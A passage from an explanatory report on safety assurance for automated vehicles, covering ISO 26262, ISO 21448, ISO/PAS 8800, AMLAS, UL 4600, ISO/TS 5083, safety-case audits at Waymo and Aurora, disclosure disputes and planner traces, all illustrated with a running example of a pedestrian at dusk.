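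*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) analyses a hypothetical case that is almost the same as the pedestrian at dusk. An automated vehicle passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. Keeping to the lane is hazardous if the vehicle is going too fast to stop in time. The functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because its specification omitted hidden areas that might contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The remedy is to add hidden areas to the vehicle's model of the world and require it to respond to road users it cannot yet see.

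This analysis identifies the decision that mattered on the street at dusk, whether to slow for the van, as well as hazards that get no integrity level under ISO 26262. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) examined a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. They rated this hazard QM (no integrity level) under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which was enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk.

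To judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable, developers set a criterion, for example that the vehicle must do at least as well as the system it replaces. They then divide it into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague about this step for Level 3 and above. They contrast these levels with a lane-keeping assistant, where engineers can cap the steering force so that the car never swerves uncontrollably, and the driver can correct anything milder. One lane-keeping failure every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a test fleet can demonstrate that rate. Without a driver to correct the milder errors, the acceptable rate is far lower, and meeting it depends in large part on perception. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk, so developers face the same problem with controllability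 under both standards.

### ISO/PAS 8800: errors in learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It applies to AI models, which it defines as constructs that make inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a study of software that estimates a battery's charge, the first step is to divide the system between ISO 26262, which still applies to the conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the AI system and its models.

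Clause 6.7.1 describes how an error in a learned component can lead to harm, as Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) explain in *Output Type Before Quality*. For the pedestrian at dusk, the chain might run as follows:

- Triggering condition: a person in a dark coat stands partly hidden by a van in poor light.
- Functional insufficiency: the network saw few such people in training and detects them badly.
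- AI error: the network reports no pedestrian for several camera frames.
- Propagation: the planning software receives a picture of an empty lane.
- Hazardous behaviour: the vehicle continues at 30 mph.

Later clauses require a safety analysis that identifies the insufficiencies, faults and errors in such chains, and not every method of explaining a model can identify them. The chain matters because engineers can break it at several points. They might collect more images of dark coats at dusk, add a radar that does not depend on light, or program the planner to slow down whenever a parked van blocks the sensors' view.

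Because a network learns its behaviour from examples, much of the work under ISO/PAS 8800 concerns data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), shows how developers can treat a dataset like a safety-critical part, with written requirements, a design, tests and a record of versions. It also describes how to identify possible defects in the data before training a model. One technique is to apply guidewords such as "no" and "less" to each requirement, which produces possible defects such as "no pedestrians at night".

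One of their sample requirements calls for at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully labelled. A dataset could meet this requirement without showing a single pedestrian at dusk, so other requirements must cover lighting and clothing. Another sample requirement allows at most 70% of a labelled pedestrian to be hidden. A person leaning out from behind a van can easily be more than 70% hidden, and a careful driver would start to slow down at that point. A dataset could therefore meet this requirement by leaving out the images that matter most for training the vehicle.

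The main weakness of ISO/PAS 8800 is that it leaves open where the right requirements should come from. Nolte and colleagues note that it presupposes a finished safety analysis of the whole vehicle and gives no specific method for connecting that analysis to the AI. Werling and colleagues similarly object that developers must work out error rates for the learned component from the vehicle's acceptable risk before they can use the specification. ISO 21448 was supposed to supply those rates, but it gives no method for doing so for Level 3 and above.

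### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, pair each stage of developing a learned component with a piece of its safety case:

1. Scoping. The team decides which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet. In one example, a detector 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
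2. Safety requirements. The team turns this into something measurable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest detecting any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose.
3. Data management. The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Model learning. Developers train several candidate models, choose one, and record their reasons in a log.
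5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement, by testing the model on data the developers have never seen or by mathematical proof.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the vehicle and test whether the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage ends with an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together these arguments form the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents such a case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

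The verification data is hidden from developers because, if they knew that the model failed on a certain image of a cyclist in fog, they could train it on that image until it passed. It might still fail on every other cyclist in fog. Under AMLAS, the verification team should therefore look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and favour difficult combinations that are rare in normal driving.

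The second stage is the hardest to justify. The team can measure a model's accuracy but not its safety, so it has to translate one into the other. Suppose an accuracy of 0.93 means that the detector misses 7% of people in any one camera frame. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in six successive frames would be 0.07 to the sixth power, or about one in 8.5 million. That would be within the limit of one serious collision per million encounters that Krook and colleagues derived. But if a dark coat at dusk causes the first miss, it will probably cause the next five too, and the chance could be as high as 7%. A detector that meets its accuracy requirement may therefore be safe or very dangerous, depending on whether its errors have a common cause.

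### The documents for the pedestrian at dusk

A developer who followed all four documents would have at least these records to show an assessor:

| Source | Main document | Its content for the pedestrian at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Loss of the braking command, rated ASIL D, with a safety goal to prevent it |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of triggering conditions | A pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle in poor light, with a rule for passing vans and a test target |
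| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset requirements and their safety analysis | Required numbers of labelled dusk images with partly hidden people, traced to the risk of a missed detection |
| AMLAS | Safety argument for the pedestrian detector | Claims about detecting people in poor light, supported by results on unseen data |

One record cannot substitute for another. Even if the brakes never fail and the detector recognises the pedestrian the instant they appear, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph cannot stop within 15 metres. The rule for passing vans prevents the collision, which perfect results on the first and last rows of the table cannot do. The developer has that rule only if someone noticed that the specification did not cover hidden pedestrians.

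### Does following the standards make the vehicle safe?

An audit can show that a team followed a standard. To conclude that the vehicle is safe, the developer must also show that the standard suits the vehicle and that following it reduces the risk enough.

Koopman's essay *Pitfall* (2019) concerns developers who argue that a system is safe because it complies with an unsuitable standard. It comes from a longer paper, *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, in which Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected sound and faulty safety arguments they had seen, mostly about autonomous road vehicles. Koopman argues that a standard's domain, scope and level of integrity must suit the system. The scope of the US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) is too narrow, because they concentrate on mechanical and electrical matters, so a car can meet them all without anyone having examined its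 software in depth. Some carmakers have relied on internal software guidelines, which outsiders cannot scrutinise and which Koopman says often fall short of accepted practice.

Koopman also lists grounds for trusting a public standard: agreement among experts, public scrutiny, a record of effectiveness, revision after accidents and general acceptance in the industry. Only the record of effectiveness directly measures whether the standard prevents harm. The other grounds show that informed people believe in the standard, which is some evidence, but weaker when the technology is new and they have little experience of it.

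Even a suitable standard may set too low a goal. The goal of ISO 26262 is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describes as "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compares this to calling food non-toxic when diners want to know that it is edible. His objection applies to any argument that treats conformity with a standard as all that safety requires.

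Learned functions raise a different problem, because conformity requires a specification and nobody has a complete one for recognising a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want the component to do and the requirements that engineers write. Developers often use the training data in place of the missing requirements. This works adequately for common situations, but accidents are rare, and the data may include few of the situations that lead to them. AMLAS also assumes that the vehicle-level safety requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the rest of the safety case. A team can therefore complete all six stages correctly for a detector whose requirements omit people behind vans.

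Even a well-specified system can encounter scenarios that its developers did not foresee. ISO 21448 requires developers to search for triggering conditions, but they cannot prove that they have found them all. If a test fleet finds ten new ones in its first month and one in its sixth, the developer may reasonably infer that few remain on the roads the fleet drove. The inference is weaker for the first snowfall or for a district with different street lighting. A team that searches less also lists fewer hazards, and an assessor could mistake the short list for evidence that the vehicle is safe.

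The number of combinations makes an exhaustive search impractical. Hawkins and colleagues consider a detector for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. Covering every combination once takes 16,856 images, without accounting for dirt on the lens or the angle of the sign. They accept that complete data are impossible for most practical systems and ask the developer to explain why the gaps do not matter. The assessor then has to judge from that explanation whether the data are good enough.

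Finally, standards lag behind the technology. AMLAS dates from 2021 and focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Several of its sample requirements concern the position and size of the boxes that a detector draws around people. Some newer end-to-end systems plan the vehicle's path without first producing a full description of what is on the road, so there may be no boxes to measure. The developer then has to devise other tests and justify them without the support of the guidance. Schildbach pointed to a similar mismatch in software tools, since developers of automated vehicles often use open-source libraries that were not written to meet ISO 26262.

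### The case for conformity

Defenders of standards can answer that conformity removes errors engineers already understand. For instance, ISO 26262 includes precautions against one program interfering with another on the same computer. If programs with different integrity levels share a processor, the team must either develop all of them to the highest level or isolate them from each other. To isolate them, the team gives each program protected memory and uses a separate monitor to check that each safety task runs on time. Without these precautions, a fault in a minor program could overwrite data that the braking software needs. A long test drive might never reveal the problem, because the programs may interfere with each other only once in many thousands of hours.

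Outsiders can check conformity, too. An assessor who knows nothing about neural networks can count the labelled images, confirm that the verification team worked separately from the developers, and look for requirements that have no test. These checks are much easier than predicting how the network will behave. Standards also make products easier to compare. If two suppliers offer brake controllers developed to ASIL D, a buyer knows that both had to meet the same requirements, but should still ask what each supplier assumed about the driver.

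Nolte and colleagues, drawing on Koopman, describe rigorous engineering as a reason to expect, even before testing, that a system will be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten teams that follow a standard, and five in ten that do not, build a controller with a certain serious defect, and that tests catch the defect 80% of the time. If a controller passes the tests, the chance that it has the defect is about 2% if its team followed the standard and 17% if it did not. The same test results justify more confidence in a controller built to the standard, so an assessor is right to consider the engineering process too.

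The argument depends entirely on the first two figures, and finding their real values would require failure records from conforming and non-conforming systems that do similar work. Schildbach writes that systems developed under ISO 26262 fail far less often than its targets allow, but he gives no data. He also thinks the targets are generally not strict enough for automated vehicles. A fair comparison would be difficult because most of the industry has adopted the standard, leaving few non-conforming systems. Companies that conform may also be more careful in other ways, so a lower failure rate would not show that the standard caused it.

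Failure records can also mislead. Koopman warns in his essays that people tend not to report minor failures when a backup prevents harm, so a system can look reliable while it depends on the backup. A good record may also fail to carry over to new conditions. Ariane 5's engineers reused a navigation system that had worked on Ariane 4, and it contributed to the loss of flight 501. Similarly, decades of experience with human-driven cars give only limited support for relying on ISO 26262 for driverless vehicles, because those cars had a driver to deal with many of the faults.

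## Using documents, audits and disclosure as evidence

A developer can follow the standards for faults, design limits and learned components without arguing that the whole vehicle is safe. UL 4600 sets requirements for the safety case, which makes that argument. An assessor uses UL 4600 to judge whether the case covers the right topics and supports each claim with evidence. The standard contains no driving test, so a vehicle cannot pass or fail it. Auditors also examine a company's procedures for managing safety, and the public sees the parts of this material that companies choose to publish.

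### UL 4600: a standard for the argument

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, published UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles, in April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the idea came out of a meeting in April 2018, a month after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. "We're standardizing the safety case," said Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor. Developers may use any sensors and software, but they have to follow the standard's rules when they explain why the vehicle is safe.

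The third edition, from 2023, runs to 291 pages, and much of it consists of "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to consider. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each has one of four grades, which determine how far a developer may deviate:

- Mandatory: the case must address the topic.
- Required: the case must address the topic unless it is incompatible with the design, such as a topic about maps when the vehicle uses none.
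- Highly recommended: the developer may leave the topic out, but must record a reason.
- Recommended: the developer may leave the topic out.

A developer can address a topic such as snow by excluding it from the ODD, but under UL (2023) the developer should then argue that the exclusion is safe. Snow may fall without warning during a trip, so the developer might argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and show that such snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk. Similarly, a developer who excludes unpaved roads has to account for paved roads that lose their markings during resurfacing. Excluding streets with parked vans would be harder to justify, because a delivery van can park on any street at any time.

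UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. Suppose the case claims that the ADS slows to 20 mph or less when it passes a parked van at dusk. The developer might set a limit of one faster pass in every 10,000. If the fleet's logs show 30 in 100,000, the rate is three times the limit, and the developer has to correct the vehicle or the claim even if nobody has been hurt. A statistic such as total miles driven is not an SPI, because a change in it does not refute any particular claim.

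UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. The requirements do not address how much risk society should accept, so two developers with very different tolerances for risk could both conform. They also do not cover whether a human can safely drive the vehicle from a remote centre.

### Who checks a UL 4600 case

The developer's own staff check the case first, and an independent assessor then examines the result. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the second edition, calls the staff's check a self-assessment; the first edition called it a self-audit. Koopman explains in his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the development team's experts do the substantive technical assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The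 assessor may work for the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm.

This arrangement leaves most of the technical judgement to the people who have the most to gain from a favourable result. An independent assessor should notice if a claim about pedestrians has no test to support it, but could miss that the test included nobody in a dark coat, because the records would still be complete and every claim would still be linked to evidence.

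The assessor's report gives the degree of conformity, not the contents of the case, and the developer does not have to publish either. A company might not seek an assessment at all. ULSE, the UL organisation that now publishes the standard, says companies may use it as guidance rather than as a certification programme. It lists Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, as examples of companies that refer to the standard. A reference to UL 4600 in a company's documents is therefore not a claim of conformity.

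### What ISO/TS 5083 adds

UL 4600 specifies what a finished argument must cover. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), is a technical specification that describes the work that should produce such an argument for Levels 3 and 4. Under it, the developer defines the driving feature, chooses criteria for acceptable risk, derives safety requirements from them, designs and tests the ADS, and then monitors it on the road. The specification's worked examples include a numerical risk criterion and a way to derive requirements from one, the step that Werling and colleagues found vague in ISO 21448.

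The specification also covers what the ADS needs from people and organisations around it, such as user training, instructions for first responders and the organisation of a robotaxi service. These can matter as much as the software, for example when firefighters need to move a stopped vehicle. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends combining UL 4600, for the structure of claims, with ISO/TS 5083, for the design and testing.

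ISO/TS 5083 has had little time to influence the vehicles now on the road. It exempts every ADS that was already operating or under development when the specification was published, and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025. Its definition of a safety case is also slightly weaker than it looks. The case has to support the claim that the vehicle "has been developed to achieve safety", and a developer could honestly claim this about a vehicle that turned out to be dangerous.

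### Inside an audit of a safety management system

An audit of a safety management system (SMS) examines the company more than the vehicle. The inspection firm TÜV SÜD completed one at Aurora in 2024, which Aurora described as the first for an American autonomous vehicle company. An audit of this kind runs roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree what to measure the SMS against. TÜV SÜD used AVSC00007, a guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE International.
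2. The auditor reads the policies. At Aurora these covered how the company makes safety decisions, deals with concerns, measures its own safety and uses the expertise of its safety leaders.
3. The auditor follows a sample of records through the procedures. If a test operator reported that a truck passed a parked van too fast, the auditor would look for the risk rating, the decision, the name of the person who approved it and the test of any correction.
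4. The auditor interviews staff to learn whether they work as the policies describe. TÜV SÜD also interviewed Aurora's chief executive, who is ultimately accountable for the SMS.
5. The auditor reports which requirements the company meets and what it should correct.

TÜV SÜD praised the independence of Aurora's safety organisation and its use of outside advisers. Such a result shows that the company has suitable procedures and that staff followed them in the records and interviews sampled, but not that their decisions were correct. If the right people reviewed the speed for passing vans, recorded their reasons and approved 30 mph, the auditor could find nothing wrong with the procedure, and the vehicle could still hit the pedestrian at dusk.

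A test result applies to one version of the software, whereas an auditor examines procedures that the next version will also go through. If hazard reports sit unread for months, an auditor can discover this before the neglect causes a crash. But the findings can go out of date, since a company may reorganise its safety team the week after the auditor leaves. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that the UN draft required SMS audits without specifying how often they should take place, what qualifications auditors needed, or whether one country would recognise an audit from another.

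### The audits announced in 2025 and 2026

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied those policies consistently. For remote assistance, the auditors looked at training and working practices and spent several days on site.

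In June 2026 Edge Case, a Pittsburgh safety consultancy, announced a three-month review of Aurora's safety case. Its assessors examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that they chose themselves. They concluded that the case was well structured, that Aurora kept it up to date and that the evidence supported the claims.

| Audit | What the auditors examined | What they measured it against |
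|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD at Aurora, 2024 | The safety management system | AVSC00007 |
| TÜV SÜD at Waymo, 2025 | Procedures for producing and managing safety cases | An AVSC guide to assessing safety cases, and ISO 15026-2, a general standard for such cases |
| TÜV SÜD at Waymo, 2025 | Training and practice in remote assistance | An AVSC guide to remote assistance |
| Edge Case at Aurora, 2026 | The structure of the safety case and a sample of its claims | UL 4600, ISO 26262, AVSC guidance and safety elements from NHTSA |

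Only the Edge Case review tested individual claims about a vehicle against their evidence. TÜV SÜD's audit at Waymo gives reason to think that Waymo produces safety cases carefully, but not that any particular case is sound. The AVSC had published its guide to assessing safety cases only in October 2025, a month before Waymo's announcement, so nobody could yet know whether companies that follow it have fewer crashes.

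How much a sample reveals depends on its size and on who chooses it. Edge Case's announcement doesn't give the sample size, but Aurora (2024) counted 460 claims in its safety case. If five of those claims had inadequate evidence and an assessor picked 46 claims at random, the chance of missing all five would be about 59%. An assessor who starts with the most important claims, such as those about pedestrians, should be more likely to find inadequate evidence among them, so Edge Case's freedom to choose is important.

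The review's independence has limits, however. Aurora hired Edge Case to do it, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says Urmson does not help select projects or influence its reports. The field has few experts in any case. When UL 4600 came out, Koopman was chief technology officer of Edge Case, then called Edge Case Research. Nat Beuse, now Aurora's chief safety officer, was working for Uber when he sat on the panel that approved the standard. Such experienced people are likely to understand a safety case, but they may also share assumptions that an outsider would question.

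None of the announcements mentions a shortcoming, although reviews that last for months usually find some. A list of the shortcomings and the company's corrections would show the public more about how thorough the reviews were than the favourable verdicts do.

### What Waymo and Aurora publish

A published framework sets out the claims a company intends to support, or its method for supporting them. A completed safety case adds the evidence for a particular vehicle, software version and ODD. For example, a framework might contain the claim "the vehicle drives at a safe speed near parked vehicles". The completed case would have to give the speed, the test results, the software they apply to and any remaining doubts. Outsiders who have only the framework can look for missing topics but cannot check whether any claim is true.

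Waymo has mainly published its method. Its paper *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) argues that a company must justify its criteria for deployment and show that its ways of measuring performance against them are credible, as well as showing that its system meets them. If Waymo set a limit for collisions with pedestrians and tested its system against it in simulation, it would have to defend both the limit and the simulator.

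*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the Case Credibility Assessment in Waymo's method. Reviewers work down from the overall objective to judge whether the arguments are suitable and reasonable, and up from the evidence to judge its technical quality and whether it represents the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The assessment also covers how the company puts the approach into practice. For the street at dusk, the downward check should reveal that no argument covers hidden pedestrians, and the upward check that all the tests took place at noon.

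In *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo describe the upward check in more detail. They separate procedural support for a claim, which is evidence that the company has specified how to do the work, from implementation support, which is evidence that it did the work that way. This makes it harder to present a written policy as if it were a result. A policy that engineers must test every speed rule in poor light would count as procedural support, but the claim would still need records of those tests.

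Aurora has published more of the argument's structure. In August 2021 it announced the release of its Safety Case Framework, whose overall claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Supporting claims state that the vehicle is proficient, fails safely, keeps improving and copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. In its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022), Aurora pledged not to launch its trucks until the safety case for the first driverless operations was complete. Outsiders can hold Aurora to that pledge only to a limited extent, because Aurora decides when the case is complete.

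Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) follows the same structure and describes the ODD, testing, fault detection, backup systems, SPIs and the process for approving a release. It summarises the safety case for the public but does not replace it. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), from another American developer, refers to many of the same topics, including SPIs and a safety review board. The resemblance is partly deliberate, because AVSC (2024) recommends a common list of topics for developers to explain. This makes it easier to notice what a company has left out, but a company can cover every topic without giving any test results.

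Some templates are open to everyone. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers one from Edge Case Research that helps developers deal with UL 4600 and the many other rules that apply to them. In July 2019, before UL 4600 existed, Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora later took over, publicly released its own framework.

In 2021, two researchers compared Uber's framework with UL 4600, although Uber had never claimed that it conformed. They calculated conformance ratios, which express how much of the standard the framework satisfied, and examined the structure of its argument to see what kind of reasoning suits a self-driving vehicle. This kind of comparison is useful for finding gaps, but the ratio is easy to misread. A framework that covered 95 of 100 topics would have the same ratio whether the missing five concerned pedestrians or record-keeping. A high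 ratio also does not establish that a vehicle is safe, because a framework contains no results for a particular vehicle.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case is supposed to persuade. Wagner and Carlan define it as a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid argument", and ISO/TS 5083 uses almost the same words. A writer can make an argument more compelling without making the vehicle any safer, for instance by leaving out an awkward test. This need not be dishonest, since engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may stop once they have enough to fill each box in the safety case diagram.

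In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

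Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet gave the ministry the impression it had finished. The defence company QinetiQ, which was supposed to advise independently, supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. Because everyone had a document to point to, further questions seemed unnecessary.

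Unlike the Nimrod, a large fleet of driverless vehicles produces data every day, so safety performance indicators (SPIs) can expose a false claim before anyone dies. But a good record can also encourage the belief that the vehicle is safe anyway, particularly if the dangerous situation is rare. A fleet that has passed a million parked vans without hitting anyone may never have encountered a pedestrian stepping out from behind one 15 metres ahead.

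Consumer Reports raises the same objection about American policy, fearing that safety cases will go unreviewed. In its February 2026 comments on the UN draft, it warned that a case could become a "documentation exercise", and said that submitting one should not excuse a company from meeting federal safety standards. The issue could soon affect lorries in particular. According to ULSE, the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require makers of driverless commercial vehicles to produce a safety case showing that their vehicles are at least as safe as those without an ADS.

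### Assessors and the search for counter-evidence

Independent assessment is the most common answer to the paperwork objection, but the Nimrod's independent adviser was not willing to read the reports and challenge them. An assessor is more likely to do both if the company cannot choose a replacement, restrict access or ignore an unfavourable result. The commercial audits at Waymo and Aurora were voluntary, so each company could also decide what its audit covered.

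Consumer Reports wants NHTSA either to direct the evaluation itself or to require independent experts to verify the ADS. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that no jurisdiction currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN draft envisages. It would rather allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers, which ISO 26262 already permits. Internal reviewers know the system and need no special access to trade secrets, but their employer still loses money if they delay a launch.

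The Alliance also noted that the draft left open what qualifications reviewers need and who is responsible if a safety problem emerges after a reviewer approves a case. Liability could make reviewers more careful, but few people will take the job if it is too heavy. AVSC (2025) sets out common criteria for finding gaps and weighing uncertainty in a safety case, so that results depend less on the individual reviewer. Assessors who use the same criteria may still disagree about whether a simulator is realistic, because judging this takes expertise.

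Another remedy is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the case. Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby built this into Assurance 2.0, a method that *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) presents as an alternative to ordinary Goal Structuring Notation. People writing a safety case must record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining doubt.

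One defeater for the claim that the detector recognises pedestrians at dusk would be that the test images show nobody in a dark coat behind a van. The developer could refute it by collecting such images and testing the detector on them. If the detector then misses 7% of the people, the defeater stands, and the developer has to improve the detector, slow the vehicle or give up the claim. UL 4600's prompt elements are similar, since each is a possible objection that someone outside the company has already thought of.

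A team that only wants to finish can write weak defeaters that are easy to rebut, and requiring a minimum number would make this worse. It is more useful to have someone outside the development team write the defeaters, and to keep a record of those that led to a change in the vehicle. If 200 defeaters led to no changes, an assessor has good reason to suspect that nobody searched hard for problems.

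### Disclosure and trade secrets

Publication would let many more people look for defeaters. A cyclists' group might notice that a case assumes cyclists signal before turning, and a local official might know that the street lighting fails every winter. Publication would also make it riskier for a company to overstate its evidence, because a competitor or former employee could contradict it.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation accepts that regulators need technical information but objects to how much the UN draft would make companies disclose. A safety case reveals design choices and testing methods, while safety management system (SMS) records reveal suppliers and internal organisation. Together they would give a rival a detailed picture of years of work. The Alliance wants regulators to ask for the minimum necessary, require confidentiality from everyone with access, and publish redacted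 versions where appropriate. It also wants assessors to judge each system without being influenced by what they have learned from a competitor's system. That is fair to the company, but assessors are useful partly because they have seen how other developers solved the same problem.

In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its internal documents, and an injured pedestrian's lawyer could use a defeater that engineers recorded but never resolved. The Alliance therefore asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court. If they have no such protection, companies have a reason not to write down their doubts, but too much would let a company that knew about a danger leave it uncorrected and keep the proof from the people it hurt.

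Much of this conflict concerns the evidence. A company can more easily disclose the rest of the case, because the ODD, the claims, the criteria for acceptable risk and the limits for each SPI reveal little about how the software works. An outsider could then see, for example, that a company allows one fast pass in 10,000 at dusk, and argue that the limit is too high. Consumer Reports also wants regulators to collect the number of miles driven with the ADS engaged, because crash counts mean little without it. In its January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

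Source code, raw test data and supplier contracts are harder to publish, and few members of the public could assess them anyway, so an assessor with full access has to check whether they support the published claims. This confidential review still depends on the company's candour. Cruise, for example, gave regulators an incomplete account of a serious crash in 2023. An assessor who can take data directly from the vehicles, rather than rely on what the company selects, is more likely to notice an omission.

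## Producing explanations of individual driving decisions

Standards, documents and audits mostly concern how a company builds and checks its vehicles. To explain why a vehicle braked at a particular moment, engineers need information from the ADS itself, and the system's architecture determines how much of that information exists.

Suppose the ADS on the street at dusk brakes late. It is travelling at 30 mph when the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, and full braking begins after 1 second instead of half a second. The vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 28 mph instead of 18. Engineers can give several kinds of explanation for the delay.

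### Modular and end-to-end systems

A modular ADS divides the work among separate programs. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction software estimates where each object will go, planning software chooses a path, and control software steers and brakes. Engineers define the data that passes between these programs, so they can record it and read it later. An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one neural network. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers inside the network, and there may be no list of objects to record.

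Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 84 papers on explanation methods and concluded that errors are easier to trace in modular systems. Even a modular system's log explains a decision only partly, because the perception software is usually a neural network too. The log may show that the software gave the pedestrian a score of 0.3, but not why the score was so low.

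Some end-to-end networks also produce intermediate outputs, such as an overhead map of the predicted positions of other road users. Kuznietsov and colleagues find these outputs helpful for inspecting the network but warn that they do not directly explain its decisions. A pedestrian could appear on the map without affecting the planned path.

### What the leading developers have chosen

At the end of 2025, several leading developers trained their systems end to end but differed in how much visible structure they kept. Waymo said in December 2025 that its model still outputs objects and road features, which help it to check planned paths during driving. Tesla relies on a single network that turns camera images into controls. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that the network can also output a 3D map of occupied space for engineers to inspect. The British company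 Wayve also builds end-to-end systems and has added language models that comment on the driving.

The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies models and computers to other developers. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that end-to-end training removes hand-designed interfaces and lets engineers improve the whole system at once. For instance, an interface that passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed leaves out that the person is looking at a phone. The paper concedes that end-to-end systems remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations. It proposes having the model reason in words, which it says allows safety checks during the drive and gives people a readable rationale. NVIDIA (2026) markets its Halos safety system as a way to build explainability into AI-based driving software.

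Modular design makes it easier to find the part that failed and test it against its own requirement, while end-to-end training may make failures rarer. A developer could reasonably accept some loss of traceability in exchange for a large enough reduction in crashes, but would have to demonstrate that reduction separately.

### Planner and rule traces

A planner trace records the options that the planning software evaluated and the penalty it gave each one. Suppose that the planner calculates the penalty for not braking hard by multiplying the predicted chance that the pedestrian will enter the lane by 40, its penalty for a collision. Hard braking always has a penalty of 6, for discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind. The planner picks the option with the lower penalty, and the brakes need another 0.1 seconds to respond.

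| Time since the pedestrian came into view | Detector's score (threshold 0.5) | Predicted chance of entering the lane | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of braking hard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.3 | None, since nothing was detected | 0 | 6 | Keep speed |
| 0.6 seconds | 0.6 | 10% | 4 | 6 | Keep speed |
| 0.9 seconds | 0.9 | 80% | 32 | 6 | Brake hard |

An engineer can see from this log that the detector had recognised the pedestrian by 0.6 seconds. The planner then waited another 0.3 seconds because the prediction software had forecast that the pedestrian would stay at the kerb. Improving the detector alone would therefore not remove the whole delay.

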